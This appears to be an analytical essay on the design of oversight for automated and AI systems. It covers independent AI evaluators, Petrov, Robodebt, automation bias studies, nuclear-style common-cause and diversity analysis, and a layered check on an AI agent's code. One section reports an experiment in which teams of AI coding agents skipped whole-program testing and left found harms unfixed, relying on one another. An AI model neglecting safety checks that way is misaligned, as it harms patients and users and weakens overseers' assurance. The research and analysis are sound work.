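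People involved in the forum had pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after he wrote an earlier post about its members' ties to AI money and companies. Their reply has some merit, because a written standard helps people identify particular gaps and close them. But no checklist completed by the evaluator can stop the company from deciding which evaluators to invite back.

### Who should choose the evaluators?

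Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic had signed by mid-October, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but notes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. The accord adds public pressure on companies to use outside evaluators, but companies can still choose which ones.

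California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to use any. A developer could comply by reporting a narrow assessment by an evaluator it chose.

Another idea is to make evaluators' income independent of any one company. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first money. No company could then reward a particular evaluator directly. But the companies might still share an interest in lenient standards, and if the fund depended on their goodwill, they could use it to press for those standards together.

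A common fund also does little for evaluators' independence if each company still chooses its own evaluator. Suppose ten qualified evaluators all receive the same fee. Five would report a serious problem 90% of the time, and the other five only half the time. With random assignment, the problem goes unreported in 30% of cases. If the company always picks one of the more lenient five, that rises to 50%, even though nobody has taken a bribe or changed a report.

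The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes changing how auditors are chosen and paid. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary, and help fund them through an opt-in industry fee. This resembles the Gujarat reform. It also addresses the problem of future access, because an auditor's next assignment would no longer depend on the company it had just examined.

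The clearinghouse would also need someone to check the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The auditors would need a right to see internal models and records, since a company could otherwise accept the assigned auditor and show it very little. The opt-in fee is another weakness, because companies that disliked strict auditing could stop paying.

Bills in Congress would give the government a more direct role. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

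These proposals meet more of the test's criteria than any current arrangement at Anthropic or OpenAI. A company could not dismiss a government evaluator for writing a harsh report, and somebody outside the company could stop a release. Government evaluators could still be captured in other ways, for example if they hope for a job in the industry or rely on the company's analysis.

Government regulators would also face political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which is one reason it prefers accredited private auditors with government oversight. A government that saw AI as a race with other countries could urge companies to move faster and tell its regulator not to slow them down. Evaluators funded by a wide range of donors would be less exposed to that pressure, provided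 neither the company nor the government could end their access.

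## When does a person who can refuse an automated conclusion add protection?

A regulator that can block a model's release has a power that METR lacks at Anthropic. A person has the same power on a smaller scale when they can stop an automated missile warning, debt notice or scan reading from taking effect. How much protection they add depends on what they know and what they are allowed to do.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

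Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre that used satellites to watch for American nuclear missiles. The computers reported one launch and then four more. An American attack seemed plausible because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. "The siren howled, but I just sat there for a few seconds," Petrov told the BBC thirty years later, as quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017).

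Soviet protocol required Petrov to pass the warning up the chain of command. He decided to wait for evidence from another source, and none arrived. The system had misread sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov had heard in many briefings that an American attack would be massive, but he could see only five missiles. Ground-based radar, which searches for missiles rising above the horizon, showed nothing, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives the small number of missiles as his main reason and adds that he distrusted the satellite technology. Petrov called the decision partly an educated guess.

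The radar became useful because he waited. It could detect missiles only some minutes after launch, so a blank screen was weak evidence against an attack at first and became much stronger once those minutes had passed.

Petrov asked whether a real attack would look like the one on his screen. He answered from his knowledge of American strategy, which could not be affected by the sunlight on clouds that caused the false alarm. If he had asked only whether the sensors had detected launches, he would have taken his answer from the screen, and ten more officers reading the same screen would have agreed. The five launch reports were not independent evidence either, because one warning system had produced them all.

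An example with invented numbers shows how much that question can add. Suppose an officer thinks an alarm is equally likely to be real or false. He also thinks that one in fifty real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of false alarms would show so few. The missile count should then lower his estimate of the chance of a real attack from 50% to about 4%. A second reading from the same satellites might not have lowered it at all.

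Petrov's question would also have led him to doubt a real attack that began with a few missiles. His case shows that a person with different evidence can stop an error that the machine cannot detect. But people remember him because he was right, so his case is weak evidence of how often others in his position would be right.

### How Robodebt removed human review

Australia's Department of Human Services tried to remove people from a decision that staff had previously made. From 2015, it compared the income that welfare recipients reported each fortnight with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, to find recipients who had been overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated the programme and made 57 recommendations.

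Employers' records gave a total for a year or a period of employment, so the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. If her employer's record covers the whole year, the system divides her $26,000 by 26 and treats her as earning $1,000 every fortnight. She appears to have hidden $1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits, although she reported her income correctly.

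Before Robodebt, staff examined the file, spoke to the recipient and could demand information from employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If they did not respond, the system applied the average and could raise a debt. The aim was "to reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" at the department, according to the Commission's report, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* describes how an online system launched in July 2016 automated much of the investigation and debt-raising.

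The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). About 60% of the 2,600 recipients in a 2015 pilot did not respond when the department tried to contact them. This was far more than it had assumed, and it meant that averaging would decide most cases.

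The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that the automation, by removing the human element, was "a key factor in the harm it did".

### Why a manual step did not stop it

People worked on Robodebt throughout, so its failure does not show that each debt needed a human reviewer. Staff ran a manual version for the first year, which greatly increased the department's use of averaging. In early 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The scheme continued for more than two years afterward, and the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 financial years.

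A manual step could catch an employer entered twice, but not the error that mattered most, which was treating an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. An employee who applies the averaging rule correctly will calculate the same wrong debt as the computer.

Some staff questioned the rule. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy. She told her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, raised it with her directors, and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The Commission found that the head of the department failed to engage with her concerns.

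Luke Baker, who reviewed debts from 2014 to 2017, told the Commission that there was "no rationale" for how they arose. The debt team used to send an explanation with each debt, but under Robodebt it was missing. InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) reports that staff also had no training in how to review decisions based on averaging. A whistleblower claimed that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already provided. The department publicly dismissed the whistleblower's claims as incorrect, but the Commission took a new manual check as tacit confirmation that some staff concerns were valid.

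*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* discusses this bias and a general dislike of uncertainty as reasons why people who recognised Robodebt's flaws did not challenge its results. Both may have influenced managers. But Taylor and Baker did not trust the system, and the Commission described intense pressure to deliver savings and a culture that discouraged bad news. A warning about automation bias would not have helped employees who already knew the answers were wrong but could not stop them.

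Refusing individual debts did not stop the scheme either. In March 2017 a tribunal decided in one case that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, and it continued to average other people's incomes.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017 and was better placed to challenge the rule itself. But the Ombudsman gave substantial weight to an assurance that the scheme was lawful from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. That department had legal advice from 2014 suggesting otherwise, and its officials gave the Ombudsman a false account of how the scheme had changed since then. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found, on the balance of probabilities, that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that another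 had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and it cleared the four other people referred to it. Although the Ombudsman was independent of both departments, its check failed along with their internal checks because it relied on them for evidence.

### Experiments on automation bias

Taylor and Baker doubted the computer, but in experiments people often believe it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they were told came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

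| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

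The table compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions raising the figures in the first column. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and doctors using a more accurate product might become less watchful or might be right to trust it more.

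A newer experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compares the same nine readers with and without AI. They examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a slight widening where one vessel leaves another, as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's false findings. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

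The unaided comparison makes this better evidence that wrong advice itself changes people's judgement. It is weaker evidence that experience solves the problem, because each group had only 30 readings and many of the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study followed wrong suggestions.

Researchers also need to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This test is sensible, but it also counts mistakes that some trainees would have made unaided. Language models may make automation bias worse because they write fluently and sound confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that had tested it directly.

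*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments covering a much wider range of tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and did better when creating something.

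They also found that combining people with AI improved accuracy when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and reduced it when the AI alone was more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. If the pattern still holds, asking people to adjust the conclusions of today's more capable models will reduce accuracy on more tasks than it did then.

### What a reviewer adds in a thousand cases

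A reviewer can reduce accuracy and still be worth having. Suppose a system produces 1,000 conclusions, 20 of which are wrong. One reviewer judges each case before seeing the system's conclusion and catches 60% of the errors. Another sees the conclusion first and catches 20%, about the same as the inexperienced radiologists who received wrong suggestions. Each also mistakenly refuses 2% of the correct conclusions. The 60% and the 2% are invented for this example.

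| | Judges first | Sees the machine's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped | 12 | 4 |
| Errors that pass | 8 | 16 |
| Sound conclusions refused | about 20 | about 20 |
| Sound conclusions refused per error stopped | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The reviewer who judges first stops three times as many errors as the other reviewer, and both refuse the same number of sound conclusions. Without any review there would have been 20 mistakes. With the reviewer who judges first there are about 28, because 8 errors pass and the reviewer refuses 20 sound conclusions. With the other reviewer there are about 36. Both reviewers would therefore appear harmful in an experiment that measured only overall accuracy.

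Whether a reviewer is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Before counting pay, the reviewer who judges first is worth having if letting an error through does more than 1.6 times as much harm as refusing a sound conclusion. For the other reviewer, the threshold is 4.9 times. A false missile warning would easily do enough harm to justify either reviewer, but a bad film recommendation probably wouldn't justify either.

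A refusal also does less harm if it leads to a closer look instead of a final rejection. The reviewer who judges first would then send about 32 cases for a closer look, and 12 of them would contain real errors.

The comparison assumes that both reviewers refuse sound conclusions equally often. A reviewer who tends to follow the machine will probably refuse fewer of them, since the machine is usually right. If the second reviewer refused 0.5% of sound conclusions, they would wrongly refuse about five and stop four errors, a better ratio than the first reviewer's. They would still let through twice as many errors as the first reviewer. Before choosing between them, an organisation has to measure how often each reviewer refuses sound conclusions and how often each stops errors.

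### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee automated decisions in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight required, so the policies give a false sense of security and legitimise the use of faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and that person can take the blame when something goes wrong.

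Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to show by experiment that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and evidence.

Robodebt strongly supports his argument. The Commission accepted that Tudge added the manual step partly to improve the scheme, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image and avoid open scrutiny of its fundamental features. Both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report in the scheme's defence. The manual step and the report both made the scheme easier to defend without having dealt with its underlying fault.

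One reply to Green's evidence is that Robodebt also did harm by removing human officers from the process. Before the scheme, an officer who spoke to a recipient and obtained her payslips would often have found that she owed nothing. Green's evidence is a reason to distrust a nominal reviewer who looks at the same data as the machine, but it does not show that a well-equipped reviewer is useless.

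Another reply concerns fairness to the person affected. Someone accused of owing money may have a right to explain herself to a human being, even if a machine would calculate the debt more accurately. That is a good reason to provide a hearing, but it does not show that the hearing will catch the machine's errors. An agency that relies on the hearing for accuracy must still provide the evidence that Green asks for.

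A practical objection is that governments may ignore the demand for evidence, adopt the algorithm anyway, and drop the human reviewer as well, which could leave people with less protection than they had. Whether this happens depends more on politics than on psychology. The risk is a reason to keep some right of human review while an agency gathers the evidence, as long as nobody treats that right as proof that the system is safe.

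The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reached conclusions fairly close to Green's and did not rely on having an official check every decision. It recommended a clear path to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and better ways for front-line staff to report problems. An outside expert who reads the rule can ask whether averaging is valid, which an official checking one debt may never do.

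### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people some protection against decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions generally come with safeguards such as a right to human intervention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee approve the result.

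Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
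- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Another article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers more than a right to object. But reviewers who are aware of automation bias can still be swayed by it, and the article does not set a share of errors that they must catch. A provider could build a clear override button that reviewers hardly ever use.

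A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to find a person in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate, although a wrong match in these areas can do serious harm.

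Under the two-person rule, either person can veto a match. If each judges before seeing the machine's answer and independently catches 60% of wrong matches, together they catch 84%. If each has seen the machine's answer and catches only 20%, together they catch 36%, fewer than one person who judges first. They may do even worse, because both will probably look at the same photographs, and faces that one person confuses are likely to confuse the other. Article 14 requires the two to check separately but does not require them to use different evidence, such as whether the suspect was in another city at the time.

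These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

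### What makes a power to refuse real

Of the conditions under which a reviewer might add protection, having separate evidence is the best supported. Even a careful reviewer who has only the machine's information will tend to repeat its mistakes, as happened in Robodebt's manual step. The separate evidence may come from another instrument, like Petrov's radar, or from checking a different question, as when mathematicians read a theorem's formal statement and leave the proof to a computer. Hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has judged the case is a weaker form of separation, because both still use the same data. Second readers in the Dutch screening study caught cancers that the first had missed, which suggests that a separate judgement can help. But both readers were human, and the mammography experiment with AI did not test whether judging first would have protected readers from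 the AI's wrong suggestions.

The argument that reviewers need time rests mostly on common sense and a few historical cases. Radar could help Petrov only because he waited. A reviewer needs 100 hours to spend six minutes on each of 1,000 conclusions. Ten hours would leave 36 seconds for each, which is enough to read the machine's answer but seldom enough to look for anything else. Robodebt's managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, which rewarded speed. We can't tell from the mammography or aneurysm figures how many minutes a reviewer needs, and more time would not have helped staff who had no other evidence to consult.

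Robodebt provides detailed evidence on authority, though from a single scheme. Taylor could see and report the fault, but she could not stop the debts. The tribunal could set aside one debt, but the rule still applied to everyone else. When the same error affects thousands of cases, someone needs the authority to suspend the rule as well as to refuse a single result. An organisation may reasonably not want to give every employee that authority, since one mistaken refusal would then stop everything. It can instead require a pause when several reviewers report the same problem, and have someone outside the programme decide whether to restart it.

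Research on other kinds of checkers suggests that it matters a great deal whether reviewers suffer for refusing. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported fewer false passes once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. This is strong experimental evidence about auditors' incentives, but applying it to people who review a machine's output is an inference. Robodebt also supports that inference, because the Commission inferred that the department's chief lawyer did not recommend independent legal advice because she knew that senior executives did not want it.

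Even a good reviewer makes many mistaken refusals when errors are rare. In the worked case, the reviewer who judged first refused about 32 conclusions, about 20 of them wrongly. A manager who counts each mistaken refusal as a failure will soon teach the reviewer to approve everything. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests that people are less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their own decisions. That probably depends on whether they answer for errors that get through, because someone who answers only for delays has a reason to agree with the machine.

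The last condition is a default that halts the action when nobody has approved it. Robodebt had the opposite default, because a recipient's silence could lead to a debt. Some letters may never have reached the right person, and others reached people who were ill or could not find old records. About 60% of people in the pilot did not respond, so the default decided more cases than any reviewer did. Silence could instead have led an officer to make inquiries with the employer. The high rate of non-response is strong evidence that the default mattered in Robodebt, but it does not show how much a halting default would help elsewhere.

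Pausing an automated process for human review is not always safe. An airliner's flight computers cannot stop and wait for approval, and a welfare office that suspends someone's payments until a person reviews the file may do more harm than the suspected error. The default should be to delay whichever step would be hardest to undo. For a suspected overpayment, that means continuing the benefit and waiting to collect the debt.

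## How should a set of checks be designed and tested?

A person with the power to refuse is usually one check among several, and somebody has to choose the others and find out how often they all fail together. Nuclear engineers have the longest record of doing this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dates concern about common causes of failure in reactors to at least 1969. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study.

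### The beta factor

The *beta factor*, written β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with its backups. Suppose a reactor has two identical channels that can each carry a warning from a sensor to the shutdown switch. Each channel fails 1% of the time, and β is 10%.

Common causes then disable both channels in 0.1% of cases, which is 10% of 1%. Each channel also fails for reasons of its own in 0.9% of cases, and the two do so together about 0.008% of the time (0.9% × 0.9%). If p is the failure rate of one channel:

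joint failure ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)² = 0.1% + 0.008% ≈ 0.11%

The channels fail together about eleven times as often as the 0.01% expected if they were independent. Common causes produce a tenth of each channel's failures but more than nine-tenths of the joint failures. The table shows how an engineer could reduce joint failures.

| Design | All channels fail |
|---|---|
| Two channels, β = 10% | 0.108% |
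| Three channels, β = 10% | 0.100% |
| Two channels, β = 5% | 0.059% |

Adding a third identical channel hardly reduces the joint failure rate. Removing half of the causes of failure that both channels share nearly halves it, even though neither channel becomes more reliable.

The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every channel at once. It also requires an estimate of β. The international safety standard IEC 61508 provides a method for estimating it, but a company that combines AI models with human reviewers has no comparable standard and will have to measure the overlap in their failures itself.

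Shared causes of failure can be easy to overlook. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the DC-10 airliner as a classic example. It had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid, and engineers considered a triple failure impossible. In July 1989 the tail engine of one DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three systems because their lines ran through the same part of the fuselage.

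### The nuclear regulator's six kinds of diversity

Preckshot's (1994) report for the NRC, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, divides diversity into six kinds and ranks the differences within each by how much they help.

| Kind | Most effective difference | Least effective difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different arrangement of components |
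| Equipment | Different makers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms | Different response times |
| Human | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities, sensed through different physical effects | A second set of the same sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and logic | Different programming languages |

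Functional diversity means acting on the reactor in different ways. Control rods and injected boron both stop the nuclear reaction, but a jammed rod does not affect the boron.

Signal diversity means measuring different things. A system that measures both pressure and neutron flow can detect an accident even if one reading is wrong. Pressure and water level are a weaker combination if both readings come from the same type of pressure sensor. Preckshot recommends signal diversity for unforeseen accidents, in which the sensors meant to raise the alarm give strange readings.

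These rankings are recommendations rather than experimental results, but some agree with the experiments on software and AI. Programming language comes last in the software list, and changing the language did little to help the AI coding agents. Preckshot also ranks two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above the same design from two manufacturers. Two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels. Similarly, Gorbett and colleagues learned much less about the joint failures of a pair of AI models from knowing who made them than from testing the pair.

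Preckshot considers management the strongest human influence, because managers control the resources and culture under which everyone else works. But a separate company may be very different and, if it has little experience of reactors, still make basic errors that an experienced one would avoid.

Diverse systems still need to be independent. If two dissimilar systems depend on each other, Preckshot assumes that both will fail. His method divides the design into blocks, such as computers, whose internal faults should not spread. The analyst then assumes that every copy of one block fails at once, in the most harmful credible way, and works out whether the rest of the plant can cope. This avoids having to predict the exact fault, which would be impossible for software.

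*Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010) is the successor to Preckshot's report. According to the NRC, it helps engineers choose a strategy after an analysis by Preckshot's method has shown that a system needs diversity.

### When an extra check makes things worse

All these calculations assume that adding a check leaves the others unchanged. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. Norman summarises his three reasons:

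- Common causes: a new guard may share the weaknesses of the others.
- Shirking: people check less thoroughly when they know that others are checking too.
- Overcompensation: people take more risks because they feel protected.

A new guard may also be an insider threat. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

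Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much Sagan's argument about shirking depends on its assumptions. In Sagan's example, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with a version in which each extra guard lowers everyone's chance by 15% of its current value. If any one guard can stop the attack, the whole force succeeds this often:

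| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's version, four guards are barely better than one and six are useless, while in Bunn's, extra guards stop helping after the fourth or fifth but do little harm. Bunn finds his version more plausible because many sites employ large forces, and their managers evidently don't believe a sixth guard makes the other five worthless. He adds that guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight, and that a larger force can put two people on every critical task.

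Nobody had published data that could settle the matter, so Bunn proposed collecting some from exercises with mock attackers. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security force instead. In the simulation, common causes could make extra guards harmful. Shirking wasted effort and made the common causes worse, but overcompensation did not cause the system to backfire. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they can't show how much real guards shirk.

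Real cases are also hard to interpret. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that they missed the fault partly because there were so many reviewers. But they may just as easily have missed it because they all relied on the same drawings.

A fourth problem, according to Norman, is that conscientious workers get round any check that stops them from doing their jobs. They prop locked doors open and write down long passwords. A slow extra check may therefore lead people to bypass the checks they already had.

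### AI agents that left the checking to others

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that measured something close to shirking in AI systems. The researchers gave the same programming tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message one another. All nine used the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's models, about 30 times for each arrangement.

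In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so each fell short on at least one. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model, scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from one task or from tests of a single agent.

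On the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data. They also found harm less often, and when they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 3.9 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it.

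That is good evidence for the researchers' explanation, but they did not assign those behaviours at random, so something else could have caused both the poor checking and the low scores. On the news task, the same three behaviours explained only about 16% of the gap.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and, in another version, told every coder that they were personally responsible for it. Making a single coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. So did having the manager write a document, before the work began, that set out what a safe system had to do. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team.

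| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The combination of lead and document was the most reliable. With both, sepsis teams did as well as single agents or better, and teams on the news task closed about two-thirds of the gap. The document did not make agents test more, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious. Caution can lead to unnecessary treatment, which the safety score does not penalize, since a program that treated every patient would score perfectly.

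Most of the coders were not extra guards in Sagan's sense, because they were dividing up a job. The reviewers were extra guards, but adding them did not reliably help. One named person or agent should therefore be responsible for testing the whole set of checks, with the authority to fix or stop it.

### Four checks on a change to a program

Suppose the shop wants customers to be able to see their past orders online, and an AI agent writes the change. A mistake could hide some orders or show a customer somebody else's address. The shop could use four checks:

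| Check | Question | Evidence | Paid by and answers to | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Are the results right in known cases? | The program's output | Development manager | A case nobody thought of |
| Separate AI model | Does the code do what the shop asked? | The request and the code | Development manager | Misreading the request as the author did |
| Security reviewer | How could someone misuse it? | Attempts to break into a running copy | Head of security | Wrong results that don't help an attacker |
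| Release owner | Should it go live, and can the shop undo it? | The other findings and a trial with a few customers | Operations director | Trusting the reports when a deadline is near |

Someone other than the author should write at least some of the tests. If the agent wrongly assumes that "past orders" excludes refunded ones, any tests it writes will rely on the same assumption.

The separate model does not see the author's reasoning until it has recorded a verdict, because a plausible explanation could lead it to the same mistake, as wrong suggestions misled the radiologists. It can then read the reasoning in case the author's plans reveal something that the code does not.

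The security reviewer's check comes closest to the nuclear engineers' signal diversity. She creates two test customer accounts and tries to see one's orders while logged in as the other. If she succeeds, she can tell without understanding the code.

The release owner takes the role of the safety lead. She makes sure that somebody has run the whole program, and the change stays offline until she approves it. She also needs enough time and protection to be able to refuse a change in practice. Before the agent starts, she writes a page on what the change must never do, such as show one customer another customer's address.

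Preckshot's method then helps the shop find what the checks share. For each shared item, the shop assumes the item is wrong everywhere at once and asks what could still catch the problem.

| Shared item | Checks that rely on it | What could still catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's written request | Tests, AI model, release owner | Complaints during the trial |
| The page on what must never happen | All four | Attacks the reviewer thinks of herself |
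| The development manager | Tests, AI model | Security reviewer, release owner |
| The test copy of the program | Tests, security reviewer | The trial on the live system |
| The company's wish to launch | All four | Nobody inside the company |

The specification, which says what each check is asked to do, deserves the most attention. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, names it as the main source of common faults in the early experiments. In one of them, three teams wrote programs to shut down a reactor. Acceptance testing removed most of the coding errors but few of the specification faults, which made up 12 of the 104 faults found in total and 10 of the 18 that remained after testing.

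The limit of the arrangement, shown in the last row, is that the same company pays the head of security and the developers, even though they have different managers. The arrangement is probably good enough for a page that lists past orders. If a change could seriously harm people outside the company, the shop should add a checker whom it neither chooses nor pays.

### Planting faults to measure the overlap

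The tables suggest where the checks may fail together but not how often, and that rate cannot be taken from other projects. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, illustrate this with the 1986 anti-missile programs. Pairs with one program from each university failed together about 30 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and about 64 times less often than an average single program failed. Suppose another project's programs are 100 times as reliable. Pairs would fail together 10,000 times less often than in 1986 if the first ratio still held, but only 100 times less often if the second did. There is no theory for deciding which ratio to use, or whether either would hold.

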